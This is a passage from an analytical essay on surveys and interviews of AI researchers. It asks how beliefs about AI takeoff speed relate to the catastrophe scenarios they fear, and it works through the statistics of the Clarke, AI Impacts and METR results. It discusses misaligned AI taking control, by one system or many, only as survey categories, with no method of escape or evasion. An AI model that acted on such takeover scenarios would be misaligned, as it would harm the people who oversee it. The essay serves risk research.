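A quarter of respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The gap between those two points, the interquartile range, was 15 percentage points, and it went as high as 31 for the other options. Clarke and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the answers from their mean) of 13 points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 across all six options.

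To judge whether that is large, they compare it with complete polarisation. Suppose the respondents belonged to six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would be 16.7%. One sixth of the answers would be 100%, which is 83.3 points above the mean, and five sixths would be 0%, which is 16.7 points below it. The average distance is then

(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) = 27.8 points.

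The actual deviations were about a third to two thirds of this, so respondents disagreed substantially but did not each back one scenario and dismiss the rest.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as one can be about the odds of a fair die). A researcher who reported a 2 might well have given different shares a month later, and that noise would make any real link with takeoff beliefs look weaker than it is.

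The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three misalignment scenarios, "Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like". The medians for the individual scenarios were 10 to 12.5%, which add up to at most 37.5%. The median total can be higher than that sum because respondents can favor different scenarios. For example, if three people each put 60% on a different scenario and nothing on the other two, the median for every scenario is 0% and the median total is 60%.

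The 50% also shows how takeoff beliefs might matter without changing anyone's broad priorities. On the single-system view, a researcher who came to expect a slower takeoff should move probability from "Superintelligence" to the two multi-system scenarios. If most of it went there, misaligned AI would still make up about half the danger, and the researcher might go on doing the same technical work. A survey that offered "misaligned AI" as a single option would not pick up the change.

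"Other" had the highest median of any option. According to Martin, respondents used it to describe automated infrastructure that makes society fragile, a slow erosion of values and institutions, and AI-run bureaucracy without human oversight. Much of this is structural risk, which the survey didn't list as an option. But a few descriptions were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the true share for misaligned AI was probably somewhat above 50%.

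Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which discusses the unpublished full paper on the survey, calls the even result surprising. Its author had expected war and misuse to rank highest, since people could destroy the world with AI before anyone builds the more futuristic systems. The essay also reports the respondents' estimates of total risk, which had a median of about 10% but ranged from 0.1% to 100%. With a range that wide, differences in scenario shares can be quite unimportant. Someone who is certain of catastrophe and gives misuse a 5% share puts the chance of a misuse catastrophe at 5%. That is about 70 times the 0.07% chance implied by a total risk of 0.1% and a 70% share for misuse.

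### No figures on takeoff speed

The published summary, Clarke's retrospective and Astral Codex Ten's account of the full paper don't report answers to any question about takeoff speed, so they don't show how scenario shares varied with beliefs about it. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one comparison between groups, which is by job. Technical and governance researchers leaned slightly towards the scenarios closest to their own work.

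Outsiders can't fill the gap by reanalysing the answers, because Clarke and colleagues promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw data. Clarke later found this frustrating, since it kept them from bringing in more people to help with the analysis. In 2021 they released only an abbreviated version of the results and offered the rest on request.

The survey team did try to find out why respondents chose their work, which is closer to the question of priorities. The questionnaire divided arguments for working on AI safety or governance into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the team couldn't draw a clear conclusion. Clarke came to think that people's reasons are too idiosyncratic to fit such categories, and that interviews might have worked better. If Clarke is right, researchers who share a belief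 about takeoff may give it very different weight when choosing their work.

In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, used the shares to estimate priorities, matching each scenario with a field of work that might prevent it. Riche calculated that, on importance alone, work on cooperation was worth about half as much as work on the harder kind of alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this comparison because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might reduce the risk of both war and misalignment.

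Riche replied that shaky estimates are still worth using when there are no better ones, and that the misalignment scenarios seemed to overlap little with the other two. The first point is fair, but Riche acknowledged comparing only importance, and the 2020 summary has no figures on how neglected or tractable each problem is.

### Speed within the "Superintelligence" scenario

The team did not make a comparison with takeoff beliefs, and one would have been hard to interpret. Of the five descriptions, only the one for "Superintelligence" mentions speed. It requires all three of a single system, hostile goals and a quick rise to world-dominating ability. Someone who is sure that takeoff will be slow therefore has to give it a probability near zero, whatever they think about misaligned AI.

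Suppose two researchers both believe that 40% of AI catastrophes would consist of one misaligned system taking control, but one expects its rise to take a week and the other expects ten years. If they read the form literally, the first has to put the 40% under "Superintelligence". The second has to put it under "other", because the form has no heading for a slow takeover by a single system, such as Kokotajlo's leading project might produce. Across many such pairs, a cross-tabulation would show a strong link between fast takeoff and the "Superintelligence" scenario, even though all the researchers feared the same thing to the same degree.

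To avoid this, a survey team could describe takeover by a single system without saying how fast it happens, and ask about speed separately.

The other four descriptions don't mention speed, but two of them include the title of Christiano's essay, which describes a world that already relies on AI. A respondent who knew the essay may have assumed a slow takeoff when answering. Clarke suspected that even people who were content with the categories differed about which details a case had to match. Astral Codex Ten's paraphrases, for example, are looser than the form, which specified a single superintelligent AI at the end of the "Superintelligence" scenario and several AIs in Part 2. The paraphrases allow "one (or a few)" in the first and one very important AI in the second. If respondents read the descriptions that loosely, their choice of scenario would be less automatically linked to takeoff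 speed, but their answers would also be harder to interpret.

The authors themselves thought it had probably been a mistake to name the scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many others.

All this affects the survey's most suggestive result. In August 2020, 69% of respondents (about 52 people, if all 75 answered) said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The obvious reading is that safety researchers had come to doubt fast takeoff and so had turned to other risks, as the common assumption would predict. The timing fits this reading, since Christiano had made the best-known case for slow takeoff two years earlier.

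Clarke and colleagues warn against this reading. Respondents may have lowered their estimates because they now thought another catastrophe more likely to happen first, not because they found fast takeoff less plausible. For example, a researcher might at first see a 20% chance of a hostile AI taking over in a fast takeoff around 2060, and no chance of any other AI catastrophe. After reading about AI and war, the researcher concludes that there is a 25% chance of a catastrophic war before 2060. The takeover can now happen only in the three quarters of futures without such a war, so the researcher's estimate for it falls to 15%.

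| | On entering the field | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover, if nothing happens first | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an AI-related war happens first | 0% | 25% |
| Overall chance of takeover | 20% | 15% |
| Takeover's share of all AI catastrophe | 100% | 37.5% |

The share falls by more than 60 points while the researcher's view of takeoff stays exactly the same.

Something like this probably happened to many respondents. Apart from "Superintelligence", nearly all the scenarios became prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. The survey's descriptions draw on essays from 2016 (misuse), 2018 (war) and 2019 (the two parts of "What failure looks like"). People who joined the field in 2014 had heard one detailed story about how AI might destroy the world, and by 2020 they had heard at least five. We would expect most of them to give the first story a smaller share.

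Doubts about any other part of the scenario would also have lowered the estimate. A respondent might still have expected a fast takeoff but decided that several systems would reach superhuman ability together, as in Critch's flash economy, or that alignment was easier than it had seemed.

The 69% figure also depends on people's memory of what they believed years earlier. A fall from 60% to 5% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 55%, and the summary gives no matching figure for the other scenarios. Growing doubt about fast takeoff in the 2010s is still likely to be part of the explanation, given how much attention Christiano's argument received, but we can't work out how large a part from the 69%. To the extent that doubts about speed did lower the estimates, they did so partly because the description contained the word "quickly".

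### What the correlations can reveal

After Clarke and colleagues published the summary, Rob Bensinger asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the scenarios that respondents considered likely were strongly correlated. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and is positive for two scenarios if people who gave one a high share tended to give the other a high share too. Clarke then posted the coefficients for pairs of scenarios and described them as "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

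Takeoff beliefs might show up in the correlations between scenarios. If researchers were split into fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff camps, the scenarios favoured by each camp should correlate positively with each other and negatively with those favoured by the other camp. But to interpret a negative correlation, we need to know what correlation to expect without camps.

Shares that sum to 100% are bound to be negatively correlated on average, because every point a respondent adds to one scenario has to come out of the others. Suppose there are six shares, each with the same variance s², and let r be the average correlation between two of them. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of every ordered pair. There are 6 × 5 = 30 such pairs, with an average covariance of r × s². Since the total is 100% for everybody, its variance is zero:

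6s² + 30rs² = 0, so r = −6/30 = −1/5.

With k shares, the answer is −1/(k − 1) regardless of what anyone believes, as three very different sets of imaginary respondents show.

| Respondents | Correlations between pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No camps: each person shifts points at random from an even split | −1/5 for every pair | −1/5 |
| Six equal camps, each certain of a different option | −1/5 for every pair | −1/5 |
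| Two equal blocs, one favouring the three misalignment scenarios equally and the other favouring war, misuse and "other" equally | +1 for 6 pairs, −1 for 9 pairs | −1/5 |

Weak negative correlations are therefore no sign of rival camps. They are what the arithmetic produces when respondents have nothing in common.

Bensinger asked only about the five named scenarios. Leaving out "other" doesn't change the average correlation, r, if "other" has the same variance, s², as each named scenario. The sum of the five then also has variance s², so 5s² + 20rs² = s², which again gives r = −1/5. If the standard deviation of "other" were one and a half times that of the rest, the average would be about −0.14.

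Together, the correlations and the spread of the answers suggest that the field in 2020 did not consist of a few schools of thought, each with a fixed list of dangers. If researchers had split into two tight blocs, as in the last row, the correlations would have been strong, but Clarke found no strong correlations. Six camps, each certain of a different risk, could have produced weak correlations, but the mean absolute deviation would then have been 28 points, and the actual figures were 9 to 18.

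It would be wrong to conclude that takeoff beliefs had little influence on the shares. Suppose every share has a standard deviation of 16 points, roughly what a deviation of 13 points implies for a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose also that a respondent whose expectation of a fast takeoff is one standard deviation above average gives "Superintelligence" 10 extra points and takes 2 points from each of the other five options. The correlation between takeoff belief and the "Superintelligence" share is then 10/16, or about 0.63, which is a strong link by the standards of opinion research. Its effect on the correlations between scenarios is tiny:

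- Between "Superintelligence" and any other option, it contributes −(10 × 2)/16², or about −0.08.
- Between any two of the other options, it contributes (2 × 2)/16², or about +0.02.

Changes of that size are too small to detect among 75 respondents. The link would show up in the coefficients only if all 10 points came from one scenario, such as Part 2. That pair's correlation would then shift by about −0.39, which would be hard to call weak. Clarke's answer to Bensinger therefore makes it less likely that takeoff beliefs simply moved people from one scenario to a single other, but a strong effect spread over several scenarios is still quite possible.

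The −1/5 benchmark assumes complete sets of answers that add up to 100%, and the answers didn't quite do so. In a preprint of the full paper, the means for the three misalignment scenarios were 16%, 16% and 18%. The means for war and misuse were at least 15% each, and the mean for "other" was 25%, so the six means add up to about 105%.

One likely cause is a rule that Clarke mentioned in the same reply. The form asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Each mean therefore comes from a different group of people, and Clarke notes in the retrospective that people who have thought longest about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously. Clarke also thought the correlations might have been stronger without the rule. For example, a researcher who had spent years on hostile superintelligence but less than an hour on misuse would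 have left misuse blank and dropped out of every correlation involving it. If such researchers would otherwise have given unfamiliar scenarios very low estimates, the rule removed some of the most lopsided answers from the sample.

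## What the surveys of machine-learning authors show

Clarke and colleagues measured scenario shares in 2020 but published nothing on takeoff speed. Two teams have asked AI researchers in general how fast AI would advance beyond human level, but neither asked them to divide the risk among scenarios. The nearest substitute is a set of concern ratings for eleven scenarios from 2023. Some of the people who gave those ratings probably also answered a question about speed.

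### The 2012–13 poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and 170 of 549 people replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years after that. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

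The groups disagreed about speed, and also about how badly things might go:

| Group polled in 2012–13 | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
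| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The two groups that expected a faster takeoff also gave a higher probability of existential catastrophe. This links takeoff beliefs to total risk but doesn't show which scenario people feared. The comparison also covers only four groups, which differed in many other ways. One of the conferences in the first row was about the impacts and risks of general AI, so it would have attracted people who were already worried. Within each group, the people who expected the fastest takeoff could still have been the most optimistic. Müller and Bostrom asked everyone all these questions and posted the raw answers online, so someone could check whether the link holds for individuals, though again only for total risk.

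### Three questions about speed

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and tried to reach every author, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The 2016 response rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Few respondents were specialists of the kind Clarke and colleagues surveyed. In 2023, only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

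For AI Impacts, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of three questions about what might follow:

- For the argument question, respondents read that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology in general and AI itself. In less than five years, this loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". They then said how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct".
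- For the progress question, they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point. They gave the chance that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result of machine intelligence, with a factor of ten as the example, within two years and within thirty years.
- For the superintelligence question, they made the same assumption and gave the chance of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", again within two years and within thirty. A note explained this as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

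The superintelligence question comes closest to Bostrom's definition of takeoff speed, but doesn't match it exactly. A machine no smarter than HLMI would count if it cost a hundredth as much to run. The period it covers also starts late, because a machine that beats human workers at every task is already superhuman at many of them. In Davidson's forecast, most of the takeoff happens before that point.

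The progress question is closer to Christiano's approach, since it concerns change in the world rather than any AI system's ability. The argument question has no starting date and doesn't mention HLMI. A respondent could accept that AI would transform research if it did nearly all of the work, but think it will never do that much. Another could reject the argument because of bottlenecks in laboratories and factories, but still expect AI itself to improve very quickly.

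All three questions leave out how smooth the takeoff would be and whether one project or many would lead it. The two-year window also covers everything Bostrom called a fast takeoff and part of what he called a moderate one, so a respondent who gave a 10% chance within two years might have given 1% within a week.

### Stable medians and a divided field

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the medians barely changed in seven years. The number of answers is in brackets.

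| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Tenfold faster progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Tenfold faster progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
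| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Over part of the same period, the date by which the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The surveys were little more than a year apart, and researchers' median view of what would happen after HLMI did not change between them. This supports treating timelines and takeoff speed as separate beliefs. The evidence is only moderately strong, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the argument question offered bands 20 points wide, so a modest change of opinion could easily have left every median the same.

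The median for faster technological progress is higher than the median for vastly superhuman AI, at both two and thirty years. One explanation is that many researchers think millions of copies of HLMI, working at roughly human level, could transform technology. Another is that "all professions" is a demanding standard for the superintelligence question to set. Either way, an analyst who used the progress question to identify believers in fast takeoff would find more of them than one who used the superintelligence question. Data from the 2022 survey could show whether the questions identify the same people, since its 738 respondents gave 1,096 answers to the three questions and many must have answered more than one.

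The median answer to the argument question was "about even chance" in all three years, which sounds like a field that is collectively unsure. The full distribution for 2023, which AI Impacts gives on its survey page, looks different:

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
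| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Only about a quarter of respondents chose the median answer, "about even chance", while 47% considered the argument less likely than that and 29% more likely. The median would have fallen in the "unlikely" band if about ten of the 299 respondents had chosen a lower answer instead of "about even chance". Grace and colleagues point out that a majority has considered the argument at least about as likely as not since 2016. In 2023 that majority was 53%, but 71% considered the argument at most about as likely as not.

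Disagreement about takeoff is more useful here than the median view, because a view that everyone shared couldn't explain why researchers fear different risks. In 2023 there were roughly 87 believers and 140 sceptics to compare.

### Eleven scenarios and the word "concern"

In the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated eleven scenarios. For each one they said whether it deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, lists all eleven. These seven come closest to the categories of risk in the takeoff debate:

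| Scenario rated in 2023 | Closest category | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | Misuse | 86% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | AI-enabled human takeover | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | Structural risk | 71% |
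| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | Structural risk | 47% |
| A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | Misaligned AI, one system | 30–71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | Misaligned AI, many systems | 30–71% |

The paper doesn't give exact percentages for the two misalignment scenarios. For each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern, and both misalignment scenarios fell below the top five. Ranked by how many people chose "extreme concern", the catastrophe involving a single system came seventh and the version involving many systems came tenth. None of the eleven scenarios is a war between states.

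Respondents in 2023 might have called a scenario concerning because it was probable, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that their results can't separate these reasons. The ratings therefore don't show that machine-learning researchers thought misuse likelier than misalignment. Fake videos were already common in 2023. A researcher could rate them an extreme concern while thinking that they will never threaten civilisation, and rate a hostile superintelligence a small concern because it seems improbable, even though it would be far worse. If asked to assume an existential catastrophe, that researcher might still assign most of the probability to misaligned AI as the cause.

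"Concern" may also include some of the factors that determine priority. If governments already work hard to prevent engineered pandemics, one person will say that the danger deserves less additional concern, and another will not take those efforts into account.

The thirty-year limit makes the answers depend on timelines as well. In 2023 it ran to 2053, only six years after the date by which the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI in 2070 and superintelligence a week later could reasonably choose "no concern" for both misalignment scenarios. The progress and superintelligence questions avoid this problem because respondents assume that HLMI will exist. If believers in a fast takeoff also tend to expect HLMI soon, that alone would lead them to rate misalignment higher.

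Finally, the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a person who is anxious about AI in general can mark all eleven scenarios "extreme". If believers in a fast takeoff rated both misalignment scenarios, misuse and inequality all half a step higher than sceptics did, they would be more worried, but about the same things in the same order, as the equal-shares view predicts. To test the single-system view, an analyst would have to compare ratings within each person and see whether believers in a fast takeoff put the single-system catastrophe further above the many-system one than sceptics do. The wording suits this test quite well because neither description mentions speed, whereas the "Superintelligence" scenario in the 2020 survey included the word "quickly".

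### How many people answered both

Beliefs about speed can be compared with ratings of the scenarios only if the same people gave both. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023 each person saw at most one of the three speed questions. Those questions drew about 879 answers in total, so roughly two thirds of the sample saw none of them.

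In the 2023 survey, the same person could probably have been asked both a speed question and the scenario ratings. A flow chart of the survey shows that respondents passed through a series of stages and drew one question or block of questions at random at each stage. Nobody would have seen both sets of questions if they had been alternatives at the same stage. But 1,345 people rated scenarios, up to 667 judged which traits AI systems would have in 2043, and 675 said what pace of progress they would prefer. Together that is up to 2,687 people, or nearly the whole sample. These three blocks were therefore probably the alternatives at one stage, with the speed questions at another.

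According to AI Impacts, the draws at different stages were uncorrelated, apart from a rule that kept the format of date questions the same throughout. If so, the fraction of people who rated the scenarios should be about the same among those who got the argument question as in the whole sample:

299 × 1,345 / 2,778 ≈ 145 people.

The same calculation gives about 144 for the progress question and 137 for the superintelligence question, or roughly 425 people in all. The true figures may be slightly higher, because people who dropped out early had less chance of seeing either block. If the base is only the 2,650 people who finished the survey, the figure for the argument question is 152.

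If the 145 resemble the other people who got the argument question, they include about 42 believers and 68 sceptics. With groups of that size, if about half of all respondents were seriously concerned about a scenario, the two groups would have to differ by around 20 percentage points before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. An analyst could roughly triple the sample by pooling the three speed questions and marking whether each person answered above or below the median for the question they received. However, this would mix three different meanings of "fast".

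Timelines would be harder to rule out. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI, while others instead estimated when machines could do every occupation. By the same arithmetic, only about 90 people would have answered the argument question, rated the scenarios and given a date for HLMI.

No published analysis appears to have joined the speed answers to the scenario ratings, although anyone could do so and count the overlap instead of estimating it. AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2023 answers online, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analysing them, written by Tom Adamczewski. Adamczewski's own report for AI Impacts (2024) is about how to combine forecasts of when AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by region, seniority, type of employer and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by their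 beliefs about speed.

Comparing speed with total risk would be easier still, because the comparison could include almost everyone who answered a speed question. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey (2,704 people) gave a probability that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 5%. This comparison, too, would cover only total risk.

### How much the wording matters

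One result from the 2022 and 2023 surveys should make anyone cautious about fine comparisons between risks. Each respondent answered one version of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species:

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
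| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer to the second version was twice as high as the median answer to the first in both years, even though the second describes a narrower event and so can't be more probable. Every catastrophe that comes from people failing to control AI also comes from AI advances.

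Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the broad version and 661 the narrow one. With samples of that size, chance would typically shift the difference between the two means by about 1.2 points, and the observed gap was 3.2. A better explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that this can lead people to rate a specific event as more likely than the general one that contains it.

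The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it was. Because so many people answer 5% or 10%, the median jumps from one to the other once half the group answers at least 10%. In 2023, 47% answered at least 10% for the broad version and 51% for the narrow one, a difference of about four percentage points.

Dividing the probability of catastrophe from loss of control in these answers by the probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole does not give a valid estimate of the share of the danger that comes from loss of control. The result is 200% with the 2023 medians and 120% with the means, and a share cannot exceed 100%.

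The answers to the speed questions have a similar problem. The combined 2023 forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Together, these roughly imply vastly superhuman AI by about 2077. But respondents who answered the other question about dates gave even odds that by 2116 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answers therefore put AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions about forty years before machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

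Problems like these matter less when an analyst compares believers in a fast takeoff with sceptics, as long as both groups read the same words. If a phrase raises everyone's rating by the same amount, the gap between the groups stays the same. The problems matter more when an analyst compares scenarios, because a vivid description alone may raise a scenario's rating. The catastrophe caused by a single AI system is more vivid than people having a smaller role in decisions.

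### From importance to priority

The AI Impacts surveys also include questions about priority, though not about which risk should come first. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people asked thought that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The definition of safety research ranged from making models easier to interpret to policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so researchers who feared a sudden takeover and those who feared mass surveillance could both answer "much more".

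In another set of questions, respondents in 2023 read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of why a highly capable AI might pursue goals that people didn't intend. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Many evidently considered misalignment important without thinking it should come first. So even if a belief in fast takeoff made researchers take misalignment more seriously, it might not change what they want the field to work on.

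### The missing 2024 results

All of this evidence dates from October 2023 or earlier. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in the October 2025 FAQ that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog hadn't announced them by May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, still used the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI.

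AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. If the 2024 survey repeated the scenario ratings, an analyst could combine its respondents with the 2023 respondents who answered both the takeoff and scenario questions, and look for smaller differences between believers in a fast takeoff and sceptics.

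## Which risks researchers connect with a fast takeoff

AI Impacts asked about takeoff speed and risk scenarios in separate questions, and nobody seems to have analyzed the answers together. Since 2025, several teams have asked more directly what a fast takeoff would bring, either in interviews or by requesting forecasts that assume a particular pace of progress. Most respondents thought faster progress would make AI more dangerous, but the studies provide much less evidence about which dangers they expected to grow most.

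### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

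The team found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching the literature for terms like "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through earlier interviewees and contacts made at MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. The team looked for dissenters and asked interviewees to suggest people who would disagree with them. But people who think the subject is silly are unlikely to spend an hour on it, so the sample probably leans towards those who take it seriously.

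Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked how AI might speed up AI research, whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion, and what they thought of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a year. The interviewer then asked what companies would do with such systems, and only after that asked which risks automated AI research would bring and how these compared with other AI risks.

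Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The paper also counts the transcripts in which each concern appeared:

| Concern about automated AI research | Transcripts (of 25) |
|---|---|
| It amplifies other AI risks | 18 |
| Institutions and human understanding fall behind | 17 |
| Power becomes concentrated | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
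| Commercial pressure overrides safety | 3 |

Field tagged these concerns alone, so no one checked whether a second reader would tag them the same way. The team used the language model Claude to classify each transcript for the paper's charts, including one on how severe participants considered the risk.

The most common concern was that automated research would amplify other risks. One participant said it "just speeds up other threat models." This resembles the equal-shares view, but a participant could say that automation amplifies every risk without believing, as that view holds, that it amplifies them all equally. The interviewer had also invited this answer by asking for risks that automated research might create *or ways it might amplify other risks*. The standard questions didn't mention power concentration, so some participants who never raised it may still have considered it a danger.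 Although three times as many participants raised amplification as power concentration, we can't conclude that three times as many believed in it.

The abstract lists power concentration and hidden progress inside companies as the concerns participants raised most often, but the counts in the paper's results give a different impression. Power concentration appears in about a quarter of transcripts, and secrecy is not counted separately as a risk. The abstract may be excluding the two broadest concerns and referring to the most common *specific* one, but job loss and irrelevance came up just as often as power concentration. The interviews therefore support the power-concentration view less strongly than the abstract suggests.

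The list can't be used to test the single-system view because it has no separate tag for takeover by misaligned AI. Some of the 17 people who feared that AI would outpace human understanding and control may have had such a takeover in mind, but their tag would also cover concerns that legislatures pass laws too slowly.

### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues compare groups of participants, but they don't compare each person's view of takeoff with the risks that person named. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The participants who worried little about the risks were also mostly academics. This resembles the 2012–13 poll, in which the groups that expected a faster takeoff also gave a higher chance of disaster. Both results concern how worried people were rather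 than which risks they put first, and the paper doesn't break down the five concerns by employer.

Participants suggested several reasons for the divide. People inside companies have watched predictions of AI's limits fail, while academic culture rewards scepticism. Believers also tend to leave universities for companies, and companies that depend on investors have a motive to exaggerate. Any of these could affect both a person's view of takeoff and how worried they are, without one causing the other.

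The paper has no cross-tabulation, but its totals imply that at least 11 of the 25 participants both doubted explosive growth on technical grounds and ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. Sixteen transcripts contain such doubts, for example about a shortage of computing power, and 20 participants gave automated research that ranking, so the two groups must overlap by at least 11. Doubting an explosion therefore didn't stop many of these researchers from treating automated research as a top risk, though some of the doubts may have been mild.

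The same method can't establish whether raising power concentration is linked to expecting an explosion. Sixteen participants expressed technical doubts and nine didn't. The six who raised power concentration could all be among the nine, which would be a strong link, or all among the sixteen, which would be a link in the opposite direction.

The closest thing to a person-by-person comparison is about secrecy. Participants who expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves were more likely to worry about weak oversight and little outside scrutiny, though Field and colleagues give no figures. This link is unsurprising, since someone who expects public release has less reason to fear that outsiders won't know about the systems. But it may matter for takeoff, because one participant, a forecasting researcher, said that widespread internal-only use of very advanced systems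 would be a sign of a fast takeoff.

### Agreement about speed, disagreement about consequences

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and what would happen to society if it did.

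The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

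| Median forecast, 2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

Beliefs about speed don't seem to explain why experts were more worried than superforecasters, because the gap between their forecasts of extreme events remained when both groups assumed the same speed. Both raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. If every estimate had doubled, for example, an expert would have gone from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%. The two groups also nearly agreed on the chance of acceleration if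 AI could do month-long research projects, so they disagreed mostly about what acceleration would do to the world.

Part of that disagreement may arise because people who assumed the same threefold acceleration were imagining different kinds of AI. In their written reasons, the experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The superforecasters also expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

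The pilot can't show which risk scenarios the participants had in mind. A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could come from terrorists, a misaligned AI or an ordinary virus, and a doubling of energy use might just mean an economic boom. The sample also had only eight experts, so one person changing their answer can move the median. METR warns that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

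### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

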